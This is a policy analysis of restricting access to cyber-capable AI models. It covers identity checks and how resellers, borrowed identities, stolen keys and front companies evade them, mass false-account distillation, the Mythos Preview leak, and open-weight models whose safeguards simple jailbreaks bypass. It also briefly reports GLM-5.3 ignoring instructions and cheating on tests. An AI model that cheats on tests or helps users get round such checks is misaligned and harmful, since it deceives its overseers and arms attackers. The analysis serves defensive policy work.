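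The government could answer that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation without seeing the weights. *Harvard Law Review* finds a close parallel in the reverse engineering of ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation alone wouldn't make every conversation with a model an export.

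A better argument for the government is that a user in a restricted country could ask a model for missile guidance code, which would be controlled if an engineer emailed it. Just Security argued in an article on model outputs that an adversary can benefit from a model without having its weights. But this argument supports controls on particular answers to particular people, while Lutnick's order covered both models as a whole, including help with a spreadsheet.

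Withdrawing the order left the question open. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department clearer authority over remote access, was still a bill at the time. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

### The companies' own limits

AI companies were excluding customers by country long before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of where they offer their services, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on them. These limits mostly depend on where people are rather than their nationality, so Claude is available to a Russian living in Paris but not to a French person living in Moscow. Companies can easily enforce the limits using internet addresses, telephone numbers and billing details, but users can get round them almost as easily by routing their traffic through another country.

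Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. It reasoned that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that some companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get access. The limit goes further than the government's suspended ownership rule because it applies even if the parent company isn't on any list.

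A 50% ownership threshold is hard to check because many countries don't publish who owns private companies. A Chinese investor below the threshold, with 45%, may also control a firm if the other shares are spread among hundreds of people. Influence can also come from business ties that don't appear in share registers. Semafor reported that US officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company.

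These limits have not kept determined users out. The Chinese state group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code, and the operators in Changsha also used Anthropic's models, although Anthropic doesn't serve China. The limits work better against an established company that wants a contract, an invoice and technical support, because it must identify itself to get them.

### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

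There are sensible reasons to consider a customer's country. Some governments run hacking groups and can order companies to help them. One of the main benefits of an identity check is the threat of prosecution after an attack, but a criminal in Russia has little reason to fear an American court. Officials who fear that a safeguard has failed may also want to act before they understand the problem. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out this case for stopping access first and judging the technical merits later.

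Nationality is a poor predictor of what an individual customer will do. Suppose an AI company has a million customers, 50,000 of them from a country where one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, compared with one in 10,000 elsewhere. That country would account for 50 attackers and the rest of the world for 95. Banning its customers would remove about a third of the attackers, but also 49,950 honest customers. These numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever attackers are rare and come from many places.

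Even the 50 might still get access, since they could use stolen API keys, false papers or front companies to get around a nationality check too. Foreign intelligence services, which Lutnick gave as his reason, can do this most easily. A nationality check also does not screen out American criminals.

A ban on all foreigners excludes far more honest people, since about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States. The ban covered the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had just helped test Fable's safeguards, and the foreign members of Project Glasswing. An attack on those members' systems could hurt Americans too, because much of the software they maintain is used worldwide.

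The direct damage to allied defenders is hard to measure. Axios described their cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss, but they kept Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they could resume delayed work in July. Damage to trust may last longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile and warned that it undercuts global safety and governance. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on American decisions.

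Competitors quickly used this to promote their own products. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported. Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who want to "control their fate". Both companies had a commercial interest, but the advice makes sense for a foreign water company that lost its best security tool on a Friday evening. If many companies follow it, the US government and the AI companies will have less control over who uses capable agents.

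Country and ownership are more useful as one part of a review of organisations that ask for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic already considers an applicant's legal environment for its higher tiers, and a reviewer can ask a South Korean company about its Chinese partners and limit the company's access. An AI developer can review a few thousand organisations this way if it has time to read the answers, but it can't review everyone who wants help with their code, especially within a few hours.

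## Do identity checks keep attackers out?

Identity checks keep out attackers who have little money or patience, and slow down some of the others. An attacker who won't show their own passport can use somebody else's identity, steal an account, buy access from a reseller, set up a company or get help from an insider. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary Claude accounts, and Anthropic checks the identity of only some of their owners. There is much less evidence about the higher access tiers, although outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

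### False and borrowed identities

Persona, the company that runs identity checks for Anthropic and OpenAI, analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as likely fraud in the first half of 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, the selfies came from many industries, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. These figures cover only the fraud that Persona caught. Nobody knows how many false selfies it accepted, though that number would be more useful to an AI company.

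Forged documents seem to work poorly against Anthropic's check. People on Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-generated ones and warn that the sellers may be collecting their customers' photos. Some traders use real people instead. The Hong Kong news site HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340) depending on the plan. The sellers didn't guarantee the accounts against later bans. One trader claimed on a Chinese social network to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres to pay villagers in Sumatra to take the check, but no one has independently confirmed that the trip led to any sales.

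Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes an older trade of the same kind, in which dealers sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each so that buyers could pass the identity check of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project.

At these prices, an extortionist can easily get a borrowed identity, but someone who needs accounts in bulk would find it harder. At $50 each, 24,000 verified accounts would cost $1.2 million, and the buyer would have to find thousands of people willing to show their faces. A large AI developer could still afford that.

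### Stolen accounts, resellers and front companies

A thief who takes over an account doesn't have to pass an identity check, because the owner already has. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's threat report both used stolen API keys. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes sellers on Telegram who offer bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. Criminals also trade accounts that they opened themselves and left to age, or that have already passed a customer check, according to DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*.

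Resellers are a bigger business. They collect many accounts, send their customers' requests through those accounts and return the answers. The AI company sees the reseller's accounts but not the customers using them. In China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, these customers include students, professors and programmers who simply want a better coding tool.

Estimates of the size of this trade are rough:

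- In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.
- IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives a figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide. The figure reached IANS through a South Korean newspaper, and its basis is unclear.
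- Okta, which sells login and identity software, found one service with 881 users, 872 of them active, because the operators had left the count exposed. A second service had fewer than 1,000.

Resold access is forbidden but usually costs 70 to 90% less than Anthropic charges. Resellers keep prices low by using up free credits for new accounts, dividing one subscription among several people and sometimes paying with stolen cards. Qian also reports claims by Chinese developers that resellers make their real profit by selling records of their customers' conversations, though nobody has verified how common this is. The low prices show that checks on ordinary accounts have not made access scarce.

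These cases are weaker evidence about identity verification, because many of the accounts probably never faced it. Qian could use Claude from mainland China without triggering an identity check. Some signs suggest that the checks do hinder users when Anthropic applies them. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in the week after Anthropic announced its ID policy, though the founder didn't know whether the policy was the cause. The search for willing Indonesians, if it happened, also suggests that easier tricks had stopped working.

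Buyers of resold access can't be sure which model they are getting. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resale services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them. The team bought access to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from three of the services and compared the answers with those of the official versions. In 11 of 24 cases, the pattern of answers didn't match the advertised model. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

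An opportunistic criminal who pays a reseller for Claude may get a weaker model or nothing at all. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found a notable increase since January 2026 in scams involving fake offers of Claude access. A reseller can also read everything its customers type, so criminals who use one risk exposing their plans. These risks probably deter some attackers, but AI companies did little to create them.

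Front companies can get around checks on organisations. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to IANS. A business register would confirm that such a company exists. Anthropic's Red Team Access is harder to get this way because of the evidence Anthropic requires from testing firms. A state could prepare that evidence in advance, but a reseller with low profit margins might not bother.

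The services that Okta examined sold Claude's Opus and Sonnet models and, in one case, an OpenAI coding model. None offered Mythos or the looser safeguards of a trusted-access programme. This may mean that the stricter checks work, or that selling ordinary coding help to thousands of programmers is more profitable.

### False accounts for distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three bought access through resellers, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers,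 which made the copying harder to spot.

Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes people had most often used to open false accounts. Some applicants had therefore already been posing as security researchers, which matters for trusted access. Anthropic doesn't say whether they wanted looser safeguards or just an account.

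In the next campaign, operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab used almost 25,000 false accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter from Anthropic to two US senators described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. They had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, mostly on software engineering and agentic tasks, as The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported. That is far more than in the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic had already tightened verification and begun asking some users for photo ID, but the new checks didn't stop the operators. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many of the accounts had to pass one, so it is hard to tell whether the checks failed or the operators avoided them.

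All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Fortune (2026) also treats the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice as disputed. But that dispute is about whether the copying was illicit. The false accounts broke Anthropic's terms either way, and they show how many accounts a well-funded customer can get.

### The Mythos Preview leak

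On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a few outsiders began using it through an Anthropic contractor's computing environment. They belonged to a private chat group that collects information about unreleased AI models, and someone who worked for a contractor seems to have helped them. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* bases this account on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

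Three members of the group had access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. They reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for attacks. By 28 April, Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no similar problems.

The Mythos leak came through a contractor with legitimate access, so checking the identity of Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented it. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access.

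A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 3,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that none of them lets an outsider in is about 5%. Anthropic currently limits an organisation with Red Team Access to 75 people, which raises that chance to about 93%. The limit is therefore useful even if everyone with access has passed a background check, though the risk grows again as Anthropic approves more organisations.

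Lindner also concluded that if a chat group could get the model, China must already have had it. This is a guess, since the leak is not evidence that a Chinese intelligence service had recruited a contractor, though one could certainly try.

The outsiders kept their access for two weeks, until Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic then said it was investigating. It may have noticed something earlier, but it had not shut them out. This delay is more troubling than the leak itself, because a restricted model with only about 50 partner organisations should be the easiest kind to monitor.

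### What happened to Cobalt Strike

Security companies have sold powerful attack tools to vetted customers for years. One of the best known is Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012 and now belongs to the American company Fortra. Testers who have got into a machine use it to imitate an intruder, controlling that machine remotely and moving on to others. Fortra screens its buyers, but criminals obtained older versions, removed the licence protection and shared copies.

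In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, criminals with a pirated copy took over more than 80% of its computer system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft estimates that hackers used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices in two years. TechTarget reports that ransomware groups using pirated copies have been linked to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

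In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare companies share information about threats, began a legal and technical campaign against the pirated copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* explains that they tried to remove the copies wherever criminals hosted them, rather than attack one criminal network at a time. They seized over 200 internet domains. In June 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took hundreds more copies offline, according to the security firm Tenable.

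By 2025, the number of unauthorised copies that Fortra observed in use had fallen by 80%. This is encouraging, but Fortra counted copies rather than attacks. It could not count well-hidden copies, and some criminals may have switched to similar tools that anyone can download for free, such as Sliver.

Cobalt Strike shows the limits of vetting buyers of a product that they can copy. Fortra's screening of new buyers did nothing about the copies criminals already had, and it took three organisations, the courts and the police two years to remove most of them. Access to a hosted coding agent is much easier to revoke. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview never had the model itself, so Anthropic could end their access without finding copies on servers around the world. If somebody stole the model's weights, however, Anthropic would be in Fortra's position or worse, because the thief could run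 the model on a private computer that investigators might never find.

### What a leaky check still adds

A check that some attackers can evade may still make attacks more expensive. The University of Cambridge tracks the price of fake account verifications for more than 500 websites and apps in every country (*Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*). An AI company could test its own checks by tracking the black-market price of its verified accounts. If that price rises from $50 to $500, the check has become stronger, even though sellers still exist.

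Identity checks also help a company find an attacker's other accounts. Anthropic has linked accounts without checking passports. Accounts it connects with DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used technical details of the requests to trace some of them to particular researchers. But attackers can easily change payment cards and internet addresses, but not their faces. If every account needs a live person and each person may hold only two, a network of 24,000 accounts needs 12,000 people. When the company finds the same face on a third account, it can investigate all three.

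Identity checks also make bans last longer, because the company can recognise a banned person who applies again. Suppose a check catches a false applicant nine times out of ten. An attacker who can start afresh after each rejection has a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. If the company recognises the attacker on the second attempt, it prevents the other five. Attackers can weaken this protection by hiring other people to lend their identities, but each new person costs money and takes time to find.

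Deterrence works mainly on people who have something to lose and live where the police would act. Companies that copy a model through false accounts have less to fear from the law than one might expect, because US export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June.

After an attack, even a borrowed identity can help investigators. A villager who took a selfie for cash may remember who paid, and a front company has directors and a bank account. But Qian warns that the police may first go to the person whose face is on file, who may not have known what the account was for.

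### Why names are little use without records

All these benefits except higher cost depend on the company noticing misuse and linking it to an account. If an intruder uses a coding agent to steal a hospital's records in March and the hospital finds out in September, an AI company that deleted its logs after 30 days can't tell which of its verified customers did it. This is why Anthropic normally requires approved security customers to accept data retention.

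Records also help to catch an attack while it is happening. If an attacker splits a break-in into harmless-looking tasks, as the Chinese espionage group did, a monitoring system has to link the tasks to the same user before it can put them back together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defence that explicitly relies on tracking users across sessions, so an attacker with several accounts may evade it. The paper therefore suggests that companies consider stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to set up.

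Resellers break the connection between an account and the person using it. Hundreds of people may share one account, and one person's requests may go out through dozens of accounts. The AI company still runs the model and can read and refuse these users' requests, so Qian goes too far in arguing that it no longer controls how its model runs for them. But it can't tell which requests belong together or whom to ban. If it closes the account, it cuts off the attacker along with hundreds of programmers, and the reseller can move them all to a new account within hours.

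Monitoring matters most for customers who have passed every check. An honest firm may later be sold, or an employee may run into debt, and its application documents won't show it.

An attack alone isn't suspicious in an approved tester's account, but the AI company can compare what customers do with what they said they would do. The five-person firm in the earlier example told Anthropic that it tests systems for private businesses. If its agent starts attacking a foreign ministry, or the account is active around the clock from another country, a reviewer should ask for the contract. A use-case review can be valuable even if the company never rejects anyone, because the company learns what normal work looks like for each customer.

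### False alarms

Checking every customer would produce mostly false alarms because attackers are so rare, even though it sounds safer than checking only those who ask for stronger abilities. Reviews of heavy users have the same problem.

A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of them malicious. Its screen catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 180 attackers and 9,998 honest customers. The company could instead screen only the 20,000 customers who apply for a higher access tier. Attackers are more common in this group because they want the stronger abilities, and 100 of the applicants are malicious.

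| | Screening everyone | Screening applicants only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts screened | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Attackers among them | 200 | 100 |
| Attackers flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Attackers missed | 20 | 10 |
| Honest customers flagged | 9,998 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.8% | 31% |

If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alarm, screening the general public creates almost three years of work for one person, while screening applicants creates less than four weeks. A reviewer who finds one attacker in every 57 alarms may also start approving cases without checking them carefully. The company would have to cut the error rate for the general public from 1% to 0.04% to make those alarms as reliable as the ones for applicants.

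Screening everyone catches 90 more attackers but also flags 9,799 more honest customers, or about 109 for each additional attacker. Screening only applicants flags about two honest customers for each attacker caught. Whether catching the extra 90 justifies flagging so many more customers depends on how much harm those attackers could do with an ordinary account, which is fairly little if the ordinary model refuses most offensive work. If the model doesn't refuse it, the company has a problem with its safeguards that checking 20,000 applicants won't solve.

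The example overstates the screen's benefit by treating all attackers as equally easy to catch. Those who get through are likely to have the best false papers, as intelligence services would. The ten attackers missed could therefore be more dangerous than the 90 caught, and the company would have given them its most capable tools. This is a reason to keep monitoring customers after approval and to limit how many people at each organisation can use the highest tier.

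A company can monitor ordinary accounts without demanding a passport from everyone. It can look for easy-to-detect signs of trouble, such as 50 accounts that share a payment card, and ask only those customers for ID. Anthropic does something similar with its general users. Qian reports that it requests a photo ID and selfie for certain uses, or when its systems flag an account. An honest customer who is flagged then has to spend a few minutes taking photos, and loses the account only if the ID check fails too.

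## How close are open-weight substitutes?

An attacker who can't get past a customer check can download an open-weight model instead, so the check matters only if the restricted model is clearly better at the attack. In July 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Then in late August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which builds exploits almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview.

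### The British comparison of July 2026

The AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models of various ages. If an open-weight model from June does as well as a closed one from February, it is four months behind.

The first part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as reverse engineering and breaking weak encryption. A data analyst with no security training could typically solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

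In the second part, the models attacked simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", and the open-weight models did worse. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading security model even when new.

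AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The ticket seller with forty suspicious places in its image library might pay about $245 to check them with GLM-5.2, compared with about $600 with Opus 4.6. A full-length attempt at the network attack would cost about half as much with GLM-5.2 as with either Opus model, and little more than a dollar with V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' computers, so an attacker's costs could differ.

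AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It is less confident in the network results than in the narrow-task results because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The biggest uncertainty is whether later open-weight models will make the jump that closed models made in April 2026. Both open-weight models matched closed models from before that jump, and AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether later ones will make it.

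The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2's security skills level with those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5. Press coverage had been more favorable, with Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) crediting GLM-5.2 with agentic abilities that rival those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the cost.

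### Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together a week later. Their assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) relied heavily on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It scores points for milestones ranging from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program.

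Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the 76.2% average of the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The score somewhat overstates Kimi K3's ability, because it never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Reaching a third of the milestones is of little use to somebody who can't complete the exploit by hand.

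On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four public closed models had done this before, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes therefore concluded, as AISI had about Mythos Preview in April, that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself.

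Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. Similarly, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, but it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a stated malicious purpose. An attacker can therefore leave out the purpose instead of removing the safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, it limited the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, KrASIA reported. It then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use.

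Several groups have tested the model since. Anthropic found that it can build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. In Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing product, but others have reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

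Scores on ExploitBench show how the order has changed.

| Model | Released | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 21–24% | CAISI and UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026, to selected defenders | 57% | CAISI |
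| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | June 2026, to selected defenders | 78% | Z.ai |

The two Z.ai figures come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Testers set up the benchmark in different ways, so a difference of three points means little. But GLM-5.3 is clearly in the same range as Mythos Preview, less than five months after Anthropic announced that model. In exploit development, an open-weight model therefore matched the jump of April 2026 after about the usual delay. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5, which was again well ahead.

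GLM-5.3 is weaker on long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security lab Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot tried to make it less useful to hackers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained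 with that material included and 33.3% for the original Kimi K3.

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot may have missed a lot of relevant material, or most of the skill may have come from training the model to be a better programmer. AISI suggested the second explanation for closed models in April, writing that hacking ability may be a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can't remove much of the hacking ability without also making a worse coding agent. The cuts also had little effect on what attackers can get, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

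### Why a lag in months isn't an attacker's delay

The lag is the gap between open-weight models and closed models whose safeguards the testers have switched off. Few criminals can get those unrestricted versions. Without trusted access, they get a closed model that refuses most offensive work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test. For them, an open-weight model that is half a year behind may already be the best tool available.

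Hardware delays attackers less than one might expect, because they can rent suitable machines by the hour, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is more than the combined memory of forty of the best gaming graphics cards. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on a Dell site lists a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs about a ninth of the memory, which is still too much for a home computer.

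Attackers don't need their own hardware, because many companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. These hosts can filter requests and ban customers much as Anthropic does, so attackers who use them risk being noticed. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can go to another. Kimi K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which Moonshot could in principle use to require customer checks. TechInformed notes that this condition doesn't apply to companies that run the model only for their own use.

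The attacker's skill makes a bigger difference. When GLM-5.2 stalls at step 11, an experienced intruder can work out the next step and hand the job back to the agent, while a beginner is stuck. The lag is therefore shorter for experts than for the unskilled attackers that customer checks are best at stopping.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on "The Last Ones". At that rate, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while the best closed models need two or three. The extra attempts cost only money on an undefended test network, but on a real network each failure gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

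Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that the remaining gap is in carrying out long operations. Kimi K3 seemed to have enough security knowledge, but it was worse than the leading closed models at staying on course and recovering from setbacks. It was the first open-weight model to solve one of the lab's multi-stage scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had solved by the end of 2025. On the lab's hardest tests, which involve finding flaws in real software, it made progress but did not demonstrate a working attack.

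GLM-5.3 has a related weakness. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it cheated. Criminals, like other users, need an agent that follows instructions, because one that ignores an order to avoid detection can expose them.

The delay also depends on the target. For small, weakly defended networks, it was less than four months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of Kimi K3 in July, though Kimi K3 succeeded less often. Attackers who want to break into a well-defended bank may have to wait much longer, if open-weight models can do it at all.

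### Is the ability in the model or the harness?

All these tests score a model, but a coding agent also needs a harness. Riegler and colleagues argue that the ability to attack comes from the model and harness together, and that restricting the model is necessary but not sufficient.

The researchers used a very small open-weight model, with 1.2 billion parameters, that runs on a laptop. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it. Then they built a pipeline in which several copies of the model read the code, conventional software searched for suspicious patterns, and another tool ran the program on hand-made malicious inputs and checked for crashes. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

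They then removed the pattern search, the hand-made inputs and a step that tidied up the answers. The model had to write inputs that crashed the program, and it triggered none of the nine flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines but named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

The tiny model contributed little to this result, so it is weak evidence that a good harness can make such a model dangerous. Pattern search and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model's reading of the code. The team had also improved the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws, so it might do much worse on an unfamiliar program. Riegler and colleagues accept these points and base their argument on the difference between the two set-ups, which shows that a single score for a model and its harness can be badly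 misleading about the model.

AgentFlow, a system by Liu and colleagues (2026), automatically searches for better harnesses. With the same model, success rates on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow then paired an open-weight model with a harness it had optimised for attacking a widely used web browser, and found ten previously unknown flaws. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox.

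AgentFlow used 192 graphics processors for a week to do this. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, that is about $65,000, which a ransomware group could afford but a teenager could not. Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with standard harnesses therefore show the minimum that a determined attacker could get from those models.

One objection is that building such a harness takes expertise. The pipeline that found nine flaws took months of work by people who knew how memory errors behave, and an ordinary attacker with only the small model would have found nothing. On this view, restricting the strongest models still holds back most attackers.

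Riegler and colleagues reply that the policy is aimed at states, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who have the necessary expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody has published it. The reply is convincing when the attacker is an intelligence service, but less so for customer checks, which work best against the opportunistic criminals the objection concerns. Published harnesses weaken the objection over time, but somebody still has to adapt them to each target, and Riegler and colleagues say that restrictions on models remain necessary.

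### Scoring a jailbreak against public tools

The question of what a model adds to existing tools also came up when the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Shortly after the government lifted the restriction, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an early draft it is developing with its Glasswing partners.

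The scale rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much ability it adds, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, within a reasonable time and without extra help from an expert.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would probably have scored at or near zero, because Anthropic got the same exploit demonstration from other public models.

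Riegler and colleagues support this kind of scoring with another experiment, in which small models generated 225 attempts to jailbreak each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read the answers and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often misclassified neatly organised refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, 45.8% of the attempts produced harmful content. Only one person read the answers, but automated graders using a published rubric also rated Claude as much safer. Simply counting jailbreaks would have hidden most of that difference.

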